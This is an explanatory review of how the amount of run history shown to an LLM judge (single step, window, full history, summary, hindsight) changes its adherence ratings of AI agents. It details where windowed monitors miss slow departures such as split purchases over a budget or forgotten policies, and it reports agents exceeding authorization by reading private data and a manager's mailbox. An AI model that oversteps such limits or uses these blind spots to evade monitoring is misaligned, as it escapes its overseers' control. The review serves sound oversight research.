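# How the amount of trajectory history shown to a language-model judge changes its adherence ratings

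## What is an adherence rating, and what can the judge be shown?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It picks an action, such as a web search or a file edit, reads the result, and picks the next action. The agent's trajectory is the ordered record of one run. It contains the agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. A step is one action and its result, and a long run has hundreds of steps.

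Checking such a run by hand is slow. Annotators for *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of machine verdicts on agents' steps, took about 20 minutes per customer-service run and 30 minutes per data-science run, even though they only had to check steps that a model had already flagged. So developers often have a second language model, the judge, read the run.

An adherence rating is a judge's score, or yes-or-no answer, on whether a step serves the assigned goal and keeps its constraints. The assigned goal is the objective and constraints the agent received at the start, plus any later change that its principal (the person or organisation it works for) approved. If a user changes their mind halfway through and the agent follows, the agent is still adherent.

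Goal drift is a departure from the assigned goal during a run, and the first step that departs is the drift onset. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), who measured drift in a stock-trading simulation, give the example of a coding agent that may edit only certain files but gradually starts editing files in forbidden directories. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a temporary subgoal that comes to dominate the overall goal. In its example, an agent already has the information it needs about a film but runs three more searches on it.

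Adherence is easy to confuse with related measures. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines plan adherence as whether an agent's actions follow its own stated plan, regardless of the plan's quality, and uses a separate judge to assess whether the outcome satisfies the user's goal. An agent that plans to break a constraint and then follows that plan exactly would score full marks for plan adherence but fail on the assigned goal. Many tests of judges measure neither of these. Instead, the judge decides whether the task succeeded or whether a step contains an error of any kind, so the results carry over to adherence only with some caution.

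### The five set-ups

The rating of step t can be written as

r_t = J(g, H_t, a_t)

where J is the judge, g the assigned goal, a_t the step under judgment and H_t the history that the judge sees alongside it. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, puts the same idea more generally: a judge maps a view of the run to a verdict. Zhuo and Liu (2026), in *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, write the report of a judge panel that follows a running agent as a function of the trajectory up to turn t. The point of the notation is that J, g and a_t can all stay fixed while H_t changes, and r_t may change with it.

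Most judges that people build use one of five choices of H_t. The token counts below are for an invented run of 400 steps, each 1,500 tokens long, and they include the step being judged but not the goal or the judge's instructions. A token is the unit in which language models read text. OpenAI estimates that a token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, so each step is about 1,100 words.

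| Set-up | What H_t holds | Tokens at step 200 | Tokens at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step view | nothing | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Sliding window, k = 20 | the 19 steps before t | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Full history | steps 1 to t−1 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Summarized history | a 2,000-token summary of the older steps, then the 4 steps before t | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Hindsight view | every other step of the run, earlier and later | 600,000 | 600,000 |

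In the film example, a judge that sees only a single step can't distinguish the fourth search from the first, which was sensible. A 20-step window includes all four searches if they happened close enough together. A summary shows the repetition only if the model that wrote it mentioned it.

*Beyond 1M+ Tokens* (Rao and Li) sorts judging questions by where the evidence lies. A single turn can show whether an agent leaked a password-like key. To tell whether the agent recovered from a failed tool call, a judge needs to see the failure and the few turns after it. Evidence of whether the agent respected a constraint the user set at the start can be anywhere in the run, and most questions about adherence over a long run are of this kind.

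### Why not always show everything?

One reason is the hard limit on a model's context window, which Anthropic's *Glossary* defines as the amount of text the model can look back on while it generates new text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* has a window of 1 million. The invented run fits within either limit, but at 1,500 tokens a step it would exceed GPT-6 Astra's if it continued past step 614.

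Some real runs are too long for these windows. Rao and Li report that 20% of the trajectories on the platform of their company, Judgment Labs, exceed 1 million tokens. Software varies in how it handles oversized requests. According to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, newer Claude models return an error instead of silently cutting the text, so the developer knows the request was too long. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which uses judges to label every step of computer-use runs that can last hundreds of steps, reports that several model families returned errors caused by limits on the context window, payload size or number of images.

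Price is the other reason. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, and twice that for any prompt above 272,000 tokens. A rating at step 400 costs $12 in input with the full history and 30 cents with the 20-step window. Rating all 400 steps takes about 120 million input tokens with full history and just under 12 million with the window. Caching narrows the price gap considerably because OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal rate for text stored from an earlier request, and a full history repeats almost all of its text from one step to the next.

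### The set-ups in use

Developers and researchers use all of these arrangements, often without remarking on the choice.

*Counsel* is a clear example of full history. For each step, the judge sees everything the agent had at that point, including the list of available tools, plus the agent's output. It does not see later steps or its own verdicts on earlier ones. The judge decides whether the step contains an error, which is broader than adherence because its instructions also cover inefficiency, such as needless repetition. Since the judge can't see later steps, it must assume that an agent that has announced an action will take it in the next step, unless the run ends there.

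Microsoft's Task Adherence feature comes closer to a true adherence rating. Before an agent's tool call runs, the feature uses the conversation history to check whether the call matches the assigned goal. In the notation above, a_t then holds an action that has no result yet.

Pydantic's *Trajectory Judge*, a component that monitors an agent during its run and can send it a correction, uses the sliding window. By default it runs every 10 model requests and reads at most the latest 20,000 tokens. When the transcript is longer than that, the component keeps the request that started the run at the top and fills the remaining space with the most recent activity. Keeping that request matters because in most software the goal g is the first message of the trajectory, and a plain window would eventually drop it along with the early steps.

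On the invented run, 20,000 tokens come to about 13 steps, so consecutive reviews overlap by about three. The component also skips a review if the previous one is still in progress. If the judge is still reviewing steps 1 to 10 at step 20, its next review is at step 30. That review covers steps 18 to 30, so the judge never sees steps 11 to 17.

Judgment Labs' *Derailment* scorer took its context from the first step only and compared every step with that. In the documentation's example, the three questions were which airlines fly to Paris, which of them suits a family of four, and what the weather is like in Texas. Only the third strayed from the first, so the expected score was 0.66, the share of steps still on topic. This is close to a single-step view, with the goal inferred from the opening exchange. A fixed reference point can also make the rating wrong. If the user asked about Texas,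 the agent was right to answer, but the scorer still counted the answer as derailment. The judges section of the company's newer documentation lists other kinds of judge but not this one.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares six methods for rating the task success of agents that operate phones. One method shows the judge only the final screen. Another moves a sliding window over the screenshots and checks one necessary sub-goal at a time. A third shows the judge the last screenshot and a step-by-step summary of the run.

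The hindsight view is the natural choice for evaluating finished runs. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), the judge is prompted with the instruction and the complete trajectory and decides whether the run succeeded. Jia and colleagues also built judges that read finished runs. A live monitor cannot use this view because the later steps have not happened yet.

### How to tell whether a rating is right

Four measures recur in this literature, and one example can carry all of them. Suppose the agent in the invented run departs from its goal on 50 of the 400 steps and adheres on the other 350, and suppose careful human readers have established which is which. The judge flags 40 of the 50 departing steps and 70 of the 350 adherent ones. (If the judge gives scores and not a yes or no, a threshold turns them into flags.)

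The hit rate is the share of truly departing steps that the judge flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of adherent steps that it flags, here 70 of 350, or 20%. The judge's discrimination is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, here 60 percentage points. A judge that flags steps at random has a discrimination of zero, however often it flags them.

A high hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Mohammadi compiled 400 runs of a simulated support desk, 300 with a planted fault and 100 without, and asked judges whether each run was faulty. A small model with 8 billion parameters flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged every clean one. Mohammadi's preferred measure compares each faulty run with the clean run from which it was made, so that an easy or suspicious-looking task cannot distort the difference. The small judge scored about minus one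 point on that measure.

Some datasets cannot be used to calculate a hit rate. The annotators for *Counsel* examined only steps that a judge had flagged, and they rejected 287 of 1,131 flags. These counts show the judges' precision, the share of flags that are correct, but not how many errors the judges missed.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce. If p_o is the share of steps on which they agree, and p_e the share on which they would agree by luck given how often each one flags, then

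kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the example, the judge agrees with the human readers on 320 of 400 steps, so p_o is 0.80. The humans flag 12.5% of steps and the judge flags 27.5%, which makes p_e about 0.67 and kappa about 0.40. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the humans on 350 steps, or 87.5%, but its kappa would be zero. Departures are usually rare, so raw agreement makes judges that seldom flag anything look better than they are.

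Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), three judge models labelled the reasons for agents' failures, and their agreement was barely above chance (Fleiss' kappa = 0.085). The paper therefore does not treat the labels as a validated account of what the agents intended.

### Why a rating can change without getting better

Suppose a developer changes the judge's set-up and has it rate the same run again. The judge now flags 45 of the 50 departing steps and 105 of the 350 adherent ones. The hit rate has risen to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 30%, so discrimination is still 60 points. The share of steps rated adherent has dropped from 72.5% to 62.5%, even though the agent's behavior is the same. Anyone who looks only at that share will think either that the agent got worse or that the new set-up catches more drift. The new set-up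 does catch five more departures, but it also raises 35 more false alarms, so the number of correct verdicts falls from 320 to 290 and kappa falls from 0.40 to 0.32.

In this example, the judge began to flag steps more readily. Showing a judge either more or less text may cause this shift. Distinguishing it from a real gain in detection requires labels for both departing and adherent steps, because the average rating can't separate the two.

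Changing the set-up can also change the question the judge answers. With full history, the judge assesses a step by what the agent could know when it acted, whereas with hindsight it also considers the outcome. *Counsel* has this mismatch because its judges saw only the past while its annotators saw the whole run. In one of its examples, the judge flagged a data-science agent's reasonable intermediate step too early, and the annotator overruled the flag. Some of the disagreement between such a judge and annotator may come from the difference in what they saw, and a single agreement score does not separate that part from the judge's mistakes.

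## Does the same judge rate the same run differently when it sees more of it?

A judge usually rates the same run differently when it sees more of it, but the direction of the change depends on the judge model and on what the judge has to decide. The best evidence comes from four studies published in 2026, in which judges decided when to interrupt an agent, whether a task succeeded, or whether an action helped. These decisions are not adherence ratings in the strict sense.

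A judge can see more of a run if the history H_t is extended backwards, from the last few steps to everything since step 1, or forwards, to what the agent did after step t. A live monitor can't see later steps, so findings about the effect of showing them don't show how long its window should be. Two of the four studies change how far the history extends in both directions at once.

### Adding only past steps

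Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, tested whether showing judges more history changed their answers about a single run of 56 actions. In that run, a Claude agent fixed a bug in the rotation-matrix code of astropy, a Python astronomy library, after a long struggle in the middle. For each action, three judge models answered three separate yes-or-no questions: whether the agent should pause because it was about to repeat a failing strategy or do something destructive, whether it should reflect because it kept going without considering alternatives, and whether it should clarify because it was confused but carried on as if certain. Each model judged the run twice, once with the agent's three previous thoughts as context and once with the whole run up to that point.

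These questions are about when to intervene. An agent can need an interruption while it is still pursuing exactly the goal it received.

| Judge model | Context | Pause | Reflect | Clarify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 thoughts | 0% (–) | 0% (–) | 0% (–) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | run so far | 0% (–) | 0% (–) | 0% (–) |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 thoughts | 0% (–) | 3.6% (–) | 3.6% (–) |
| GPT-5.4 | run so far | 14.3% (0.167) | 32.1% (0.087) | 23.2% (–) |
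| Claude | 3 thoughts | 12.5% (–) | 23.2% (0.222) | 21.4% (0.143) |
| Claude | run so far | 7.1% (–) | 32.1% (0.174) | 14.3% (0.200) |

The percentages are the share of the 56 actions that the judge flagged. The number in brackets is the F1 score against the main annotator's labels, which combines precision and hit rate:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (flags + labelled actions)

A dash marks a cell without an F1 value, because none of the flags was correct or there were no flags at all.

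When the judges saw the full run, GPT-5.4's flags across the three questions rose from 4 to 39. GPT-5.4 mini never flagged anything. Claude's flags fell from 32 to 30, with more calls for reflection and fewer of the other two kinds. Modgil concludes that the larger models rise above zero only when they see the full run, which fits GPT-5.4 but not Claude.

The number of correct flags can be calculated from the F1 values because the main annotator marked 4 actions for a pause, 5 for reflection and 2 for clarification. GPT-5.4 was correct on 2 of its 39 flags, and Claude was correct on 3 with either view. The longer view changed how often the judges called for an intervention but made very little difference to how often they agreed with the annotator.

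Some of the differences are probably noise. Claude judged the same run twice with the same three thoughts of context. It flagged 6 actions for reflection in the earlier session (F1 0.545) and 13 in the repeat (F1 0.222). That difference of 7 flags is larger than the difference of 5 between its short and full views on the same question, so Claude's results give no good reason to think that the view mattered. GPT-5.4's jump is much larger, but Modgil reports no repeat for that model. The short view contains only the agent's thoughts, while the full run presumably also includes tool calls and their results, so GPT-5.4 may have reacted to error messages rather than to the extra length.

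The labels are also an unreliable standard. Three annotators with the same instructions flagged 8, 6 and 15 of the 56 actions, and all three never flagged the same action. Their agreement on where to intervene, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.047, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The F1 values use one annotator's labels, so a judge with a low F1 may just agree more with a different annotator.

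The erratum that opens the paper's second version concerns a different detector, whose software the judges did not use. That detector simulates an agent's frustration and raises an alarm when the level gets too high. Version 1 attributed its near-constant alarms to agents that never recovered, but the software had no way to register a recovery.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) also added only past steps. At each step of a run, Claude Haiku judged whether the action was a safety violation, seeing either no earlier steps or the three most recent actions. Of the 72 test runs, 38 contained a violation. With the extra context, the judge caught 22 of those runs (57.9%), up from 20 (52.6%), but it also raised a false alarm on 16 of the 34 safe runs (47.1%), up from 13 (38.2%). Discrimination, measured as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, fell from about 14 percentage points to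 11.

The 95% confidence intervals for the two versions overlap heavily (37–68% against 42–72% for the hit rate), so the safest reading is that three actions of context made no measurable difference. The labels come mostly from rules about tool names and file sensitivity. These rules can't show whether the agent removed private details from an email before sending it, so the judge may have been right about some runs where it seemed wrong.

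GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku both flagged more when they saw more of the trajectory history, but neither clearly got better at distinguishing what should be flagged from what shouldn't. This would be expected if the extra text only made them more likely to flag.

### Single steps against the whole run

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) compares two amounts of history that are much further apart, the whole run and a single step. Agents in this benchmark operate 26 purpose-built apps on a simulated iPhone, for up to 50 steps per task. Each task has a checklist of about eight criteria. The main judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, reads the whole finished run, including every action, a screenshot for each step and the final answer. In the other version, the judge rates each step in a separate call. It sees one screenshot, the agent's action and the agent's reasoning, and lists the criteria that are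 now met. A criterion counts as met for the run if the judge listed it at any step.

Four annotators graded 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, which came to 1,094 criteria. The two versions of the judge disagreed with each other about task success on 23% of these runs, or roughly 29 of them. The whole-run version was closer to the humans on every measure except one:

| Compared with the annotators | Whole run | One step at a time |
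|---|---|---|
| Agreement on task success | 89% (kappa 0.77) | 80% (kappa 0.61) |
| Agreement on criteria | 86% (kappa 0.69) | 81% (kappa 0.51) |
| Unmet criteria that the judge passed | 79 | 188 |
| Met criteria that the judge rejected | 69 | about 20 |

The figure of about 20 is estimated from the published accuracy. On average, the single-step judge marked 83% of a run's criteria as met, compared with 70% for the annotators.

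An unmet criterion is roughly the counterpart of a departing step, because it is what the judge ought to flag. The annotators counted 67% of all criteria as met, which leaves about 360 unmet. The whole-run judge caught 78% of the unmet criteria and wrongly rejected 9% of the met ones. The single-step judge caught 48% and wrongly rejected about 3%. Discrimination, the difference between these two rates, was therefore about 69 points for the whole run and 45 for single steps. The whole-run judge was better at telling unmet criteria from met ones, as well as readier to flag.

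Part of the leniency comes from the rule for combining the steps, which takes the maximum over all of them. Suppose the agent never meets a certain criterion, and at each step the judge has a small chance e of wrongly listing it as met. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong listing over n steps is

1 − (1 − e)^n

Opus's runs in this setting averaged 34 steps. By the formula, a judge with a 2% error rate at each step (e = 2%) would pass 50% of the unmet criteria in a run of that length, close to the 52% that the single-step judge actually passed. Real errors are not independent, so the 2% is only an illustration. The rule also ignores reversals, so if an agent adds an item to a basket and later removes it, the criterion about the basket stays met.

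*VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark of interactive tasks, applies the same rule. Its judge reads a long run in segments through a sliding window and carries a record of the criteria from one segment to the next, so a criterion met in any segment stays marked as met.

For constraints, a developer would instead take the minimum rating over steps, because an agent has kept to an instruction such as "never edit files outside this folder" only if it did so at every step. A single wrong verdict then makes an adherent run look like a departure. With the same 2% error rate and 34 steps, about half of all faultless runs would fail. Showing a judge one step at a time can therefore make it look lenient or harsh, depending on how the developer combines the ratings.

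The experiment does not isolate the effect of showing the judge more of the run, because the two judges' prompts also differ in other ways. The single-step judge reads the agent's reasoning, which the whole-run prompt omits, and an agent that announces success may persuade the judge that it succeeded. The whole-run judge has to give a reason for each criterion, while the single-step judge returns only a list of numbers. The whole-run judge also sees what happened both before and after each step. Jang and colleagues kept the whole-run view and tried six judge models. Kappa on task success ranged from 0.51 for GPT-5.4 to 0.79 for Gemini 3 Flash, a wider range than the gap between the two views.

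### Final screen, window, summary or full sequence

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* covers more ways of showing a run to the judge than any of the other studies. It used six methods, each with five judge models, to rate task success on 931 human-labelled phone runs. Each average in this table is the unweighted mean of a method's five published accuracies.

| What the judge sees | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
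|---|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot and its interface elements | 76.4% | 83.8% | 79.6% |
| Sliding window over screenshots, one sub-goal at a time | 78.1% | 83.7% | 81.0% |
| All actions and screen contents, as text | 79.0% | 88.2% | 84.7% |
| All screenshots, with the agent's taps marked | 80.1% | 90.6% | 85.5% |
| Last screenshot, interface elements and a step-by-step summary | 82.8% | 89.3% | 86.1% |
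| Actions and up to 48 screenshots | 84.9% | 90.9% | 87.7% |

The two narrowest views rank last, and the summary does about as well as the full sequences. But the methods differ in more than how much of the run the judge sees, so these results don't establish that a window is a poor choice or a summary a good one. Each method has its own prompt. The last-screenshot and sliding-window methods come from one earlier benchmark and ran at a sampling temperature of 0.7, which makes the output more random, while the other judges ran at zero where the model allowed it. The sliding-window method also has a model break the task into sub-goals first, and a badly chosen sub-goal can lead the judge to fail a successful run however much of it the judge sees.

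Across all 30 combinations of method and judge model, the method accounts for 49% of the variance in accuracy and the model for 21%. Without the two weakest methods, the method accounts for 11% and the model for 49%, so the choice of model mattered more among the four remaining methods, which all give some account of the whole run.

Both judges accepted more runs with the method that shows all screenshots than with the one that shows only the last, a change that accuracy alone doesn't show. GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate rose from 62% to 96% for successful runs and from 7% to 15% for failed ones, so it became much better at telling the two apart. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rate rose from 83% to 98% for successful runs but doubled from 20% to 40% for failed ones, so it became slightly worse at telling them apart.

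*Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) provides some support for that result. A judge based on Qwen2.5VL was more accurate with only the final screenshot (0.822) than with the raw sequence of screenshots and actions. The best results came from a third version, in which a model first extracted the evidence from each step.

For phone tasks, judges gave more generous ratings when they saw more of the run, whereas in *iOSWorld* the single-step judge was more generous. These findings are compatible because a judge that sees only the last screen misses earlier successes, while a single-step judge sees every screen in turn and needs only one favourable reading to count the run as a success. For example, a last-screen judge misses a success when an agent creates a folder and then navigates away from it.

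*Image resolution.* The phone benchmark also includes a more controlled test, with one prompt throughout. It varied the number of screenshots while keeping the cost about equal, so that more screenshots meant smaller ones:

| Screenshots | Resolution | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/4 | 86.5% | 91.2% |
| 48 | 1/16 | 85.6% | 90.6% |
| 192 | 1/64 | 82.3% | 86.6% |

The judges do worse in the last row, but that row adds history for only the 12 of 931 runs that have more than 48 screenshots. For the other 919, the judges saw the same screens at lower resolution. The drop of about four points for GPT-5-mini is therefore almost entirely an effect of resolution.

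A separate test, which is more informative about history, varied the number of screenshots GPT-5-mini saw. It judged success correctly 89.6% of the time with a limit of 8 screenshots and 90.8% with a limit of 48. The limit of 8 removed screenshots from 62% of the runs, but the prompt also described each step in text and named the agent's actions, so the judge could probably infer much of what the missing screenshots showed. A wrong turn halfway through a run might be harder to catch from a similar sample, because this test was about success and always included the last screenshot.

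Mohammadi separates the effect of how much the judge sees from the effect of its instructions. The judge of the simulated support desk saw either just the customer's request and the final reply or all the steps, and it was told either to judge the reply or to check each step. Mohammadi tested all four combinations on the same runs in one session. In 200 of the faulty runs, the reply was identical to that of the clean run, so only the earlier steps could reveal the fault.

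When the judge saw only the reply, its discrimination on these 200 faults was essentially zero under both instructions. When it saw all the steps, discrimination was 69 points if it was told to assess the reply and 100 if it was told to check each step. The judge therefore needed to see the steps, and the instruction to check them added 31 points. If Mohammadi had compared only a reply-only judge told to assess the reply with an all-steps judge told to check the steps, all 100 points would have been attributed to showing the steps. On faults that did change the reply, adding the steps made no measurable difference.

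A judge's ratings can change over time even with the same input. The reply-only judge in the same experiment had rated the same 400 runs two months earlier, on an older version of the software that runs the model. When it rated them again with unchanged input, it repeated its verdict on only 289, and its flags on clean runs fell from 33 to 23. A developer who tests a short view in August and a long one in October could easily mistake such a shift for an effect of the longer view.

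### Adding the future

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed only how far into the run the judge could see, keeping the judge model, the action and the question the same. The runs come from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation in which an agent types commands such as "open microwave". Six judge models were asked whether the action made a useful contribution towards the goal, and each returned a score between 0 and 1. They were told not to discount earlier progress because of later failure, or excuse a detour because of later success.

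In the prefix view, the judge sees everything up to and including the action, but not its result. In the hindsight view, it sees the whole run, with any explicit success label removed. Both views contain the complete past, so they differ only in whether the judge also sees what came after the action. No other work covered here separates past from future as clearly.

The first comparison used situations in which an agent has reached the destination with an object that it still has to clean, heat or cool, and could easily put it down too soon. The judges rated the agent's next action in runs that later succeeded. JEV, a commercial model built for this kind of scoring, gave an average rating of 0.41 with the prefix and 0.59 with hindsight. The other five models also gave higher ratings with hindsight.

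A second comparison suggests that hindsight affects some actions' scores more than others. This was in doubt because every run in the first comparison ended well, which might have raised all the scores equally. The second comparison covered 2,849 actions in 167 runs and ranked the actions within each run by JEV's score. An equal increase would leave the order unchanged. Adding an action's own result to the prefix moved actions by 1.95 places on average, and showing the whole run moved them 3.30 places from their prefix-only ranks. That is a large change, since the runs averaged 17 actions and randomly reshuffling 17 items would move each by about 5.6 places on average.

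A good part of this change in the ratings comes from showing the judge the action's result. A step includes its result, so the prefix plus the result corresponds to the full-history set-up. The rest of the change comes from steps that a live monitor could not have seen.

One run shows what happens in detail. The task was to put a heated mug in a cabinet.

| Step | Action | Prefix | With its result | Whole run |
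|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 2 | look again | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 3 | go to coffee machine | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 4 | take mug | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 5 | go to cabinet | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 6 | put unheated mug in cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 7 | take mug back out | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 8 | go to microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 9 | open microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
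| 10 | heat mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 11 | go to cabinet | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 12 | put heated mug in cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

At step 6, the agent mistakenly puts the mug away cold. With only the prefix, JEV gave that step 0.79 and the next three, in which the agent corrects itself, between 0.20 and 0.23. A monitor that flagged every score below 0.5 would have missed the mistake and flagged the three corrective steps. It would have flagged seven of the 12 actions from the prefix but only two with hindsight. The pointless second look scored low with or without hindsight, since the judge can recognise a repetition without seeing later steps.

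The judge in this example rated contribution, which is not quite the same as adherence. Even with the assigned goal and the whole past in its prompt, it got the order of the subgoals wrong until it saw the mug being heated. This suggests that a live judge could have trouble locating the onset of drift.

The benefit of hindsight also depends on the question asked. Liu and colleagues also tried asking whether the task would succeed after the action. With the whole run visible, the answer is nearly the same for every action. JEV scored actions that completed a subgoal only 0.05 higher than actions that did nothing, compared with 0.36 when the question was about contribution.

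They then used the scores to train a small model to act in ALFWorld, which indirectly tests the scores' quality. Hindsight raised the trained model's success rate from 78.3% to 82.9% with the contribution question, but lowered it from 79.0% to 69.3% with the success question.

### What the four studies establish together

A judge can rate the same run differently when it sees more of it. Liu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, because they varied nothing else and the ratings of all six models moved in the same direction. However, their evidence is about showing the judge later steps. The evidence for showing only earlier steps is GPT-5.4's jump from 4 flags to 39 on a single run, which is too large to dismiss but was not repeated.

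Developers can't apply a standard correction because showing a judge more of a run has no consistent effect. A longer view made GPT-5.4 flag more but didn't change GPT-5.4 mini's behavior. Judges of phone tasks became more generous when they saw all the screens instead of just the last, while the *iOSWorld* judge became stricter when it saw the whole run instead of one step at a time.

These studies don't clearly show that more history improves a judge's ratings of individual steps. Two comparisons gave a step-by-step judge more of the past and changed nothing else, and neither found a clear gain in discrimination. *iOSWorld* and the phone benchmark did find better agreement with humans, but their judges rated finished runs and also differed in their prompts. Mohammadi's experiment shows that earlier steps help when they hold the only evidence of a fault, but there too the judge rated the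 run as a whole.

None of these studies compares adherence ratings based on full history, a sliding window and a summary while keeping the judge and the question the same. The phone benchmark includes versions of all three but rates task success and changes the prompt along with the view. Modgil compares a window with full history and suggests trying a summary in future work. The runs are also short. Modgil's had 56 actions, *iOSWorld* stopped at 50 steps and ALFWorld at 30, and hardly any of the phone runs had more than 48 screens. A 20-step window would cover a large part of most of these runs, but only a twentieth of a 400-step run.

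## When does a judge that sees only recent steps miss a slow departure?

A judge with a sliding window can miss a departure if the evidence is in steps the window has dropped, or if it builds up over more steps than the window holds. Otherwise, the judge loses nothing by ignoring the rest of the run.

To make this exact, call the last k − 1 steps before step t the window W_t, and let v be the correct verdict on step t. The window loses nothing if

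v(g, H, a_t) = v(g, H′, a_t)

for any two histories H and H′ that end with the same W_t. In other words, once the judge knows the goal and the last k steps, nothing that happened earlier could change the right answer.

If the condition fails, two runs can look identical through the window even though step t departs from the goal in only one of them. The judge receives the same input both times, so it is equally likely to flag either step. Over many such pairs, its hit rate equals its false-alarm rate, and its discrimination is zero. A stronger judge model has the same problem. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about checks on single steps in company workflows. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments, but the argument holds without them and applies equally to a window of 10 or 20 steps.

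### A limit on a running total

For example, an agent might be allowed to spend up to $1,000 on office supplies and make 60 purchases of $25, one per step. The first 40 steps are adherent because the purchases total exactly $1,000. The last 20 are departures because each adds spending beyond the limit.

A ten-step window never shows more than $250 of spending. From the tenth purchase onwards every window looks the same, so the judge has to treat purchases 10 to 60 alike. If it flags none of them, its hit rate is zero. If it flags them all, it catches the 20 departures but also flags 31 of the 40 adherent purchases, a false-alarm rate of 78%.

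A longer window reduces the false alarms. If the judge again flags every purchase from the point where all windows look the same, it wrongly flags 21 adherent purchases with a 20-step window and only one with a 40-step window. To establish that the agent has broken the limit, though, it has to see 41 purchases. In general, for a limit L and payments of size c, the judge needs to see

⌊L / c⌋ + 1

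payments, where the brackets mean rounding down. With $10 purchases that is 101. Other activity between purchases stretches the window further: if the agent takes five steps over each $25 purchase, because it searches and compares prices first, 41 purchases span about 200 steps.

If the same agent instead buys a single laptop for $1,200, that one step exceeds the whole limit. A judge that knows the limit needs no history to catch this, so it does as well with only the recent steps as with the full run.

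For the slow version, it matters what else the judge sees besides the ten steps. This is what it can work out at purchase 41:

| What the judge sees | Spending it can establish | Limit it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Last 10 steps | $250 | none |
| Last 10 steps and the goal | $250 | $1,000 |
| Last 10 steps and a running total | $1,025 | none |
| Last 10 steps, the goal and a running total | $1,025 | $1,000 |
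| Full history and the goal | $1,025, if it adds up 41 amounts correctly | $1,000 |

The second row is probably the most misleading, because a judge that compares $250 with $1,000 seems to have a good reason to rate the purchase adherent. A judge given both the goal and the total would not need the other nine steps.

The total should come from the payment records, not the agent's own remarks. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five frontier agents to estimate, as they worked, how much more budget they would need. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed. Forecasting future costs is harder than adding up past ones, but a comment such as "still well within budget" remains weak evidence.

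A check that was correct when made can become outdated, as an insurance example from Kurady and colleagues illustrates. A company requires a manager to review any application with more than $250,000 in past losses. The first document lists $210,000, so the application correctly passes. A later document adds a valid claim of $75,000, which brings the total to $285,000, but nobody repeats the check. A judge that sees only the steps around one document would see either a correct check or a correctly recorded claim. It can detect the problem only if it sees the steps around both documents or keeps a running total.

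### Constraints and permissions from earlier in the run

Some monitoring software still shows the judge the opening request after removing the early steps. That works if the request contains every constraint, but an agent can also learn constraints later.

This happens in an experiment in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026). A model helps debug a web application, and at its second turn the user tells it to read a policy file with eight rules. A window of recent steps that also kept the first message would soon lose all eight. They are formatting rules, which stand in for security rules because software can check them exactly. One bans bullet points, and another requires an incident number in every response.

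With 20 extra tool descriptions in its context, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, though it included the incident number every time. A judge with the ban in its context could spot a violation from one response, but a judge whose context no longer included the policy file would see a tidy report with the right incident number. Gamage tested agents, not judges, and only three of the four models with rule-by-rule results showed this pattern, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules.

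A judge that sees only recent steps can also wrongly flag an adherent step because it can't see that the user permitted it. Suppose an agent may not email customers, but at step 30 the user approves one notice to all of them, which the agent sends at step 200. A judge that sees only the original goal and the last 20 steps will flag the email, so the goal shown to the judge has to include approved changes.

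*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* measures how often agents overstep boundaries that stay fixed for a whole run. Its 648 tasks limit which data the agent may access, which tools it may use, how far it may extend the task and how long it may continue. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact record, but the drifting agent also reads private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox. Across the 13 models, the share of runs with a violation ranged from 3% to 61%, even though 86% of the tasks analysed had at least one successful run without any violation. The tasks were designed to include tempting shortcuts, so these rates don't estimate how often agents drift in ordinary use.

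The benchmark detects violations by comparing each tool call with a list of forbidden calls, so anyone who has the list can identify a violation from a single step. The designers placed the temptation in the results of permitted calls, where a lookup returns some detail that makes the forbidden call look like a natural next step. A judge that has only the recent steps therefore sees a plausible reason for the violation, and perhaps nothing against it. Common sense can partly make up for this, since some of the boundaries are ordinary professional norms. A judge may well object to an agent reading a manager's mailbox without having seen any rule about it.

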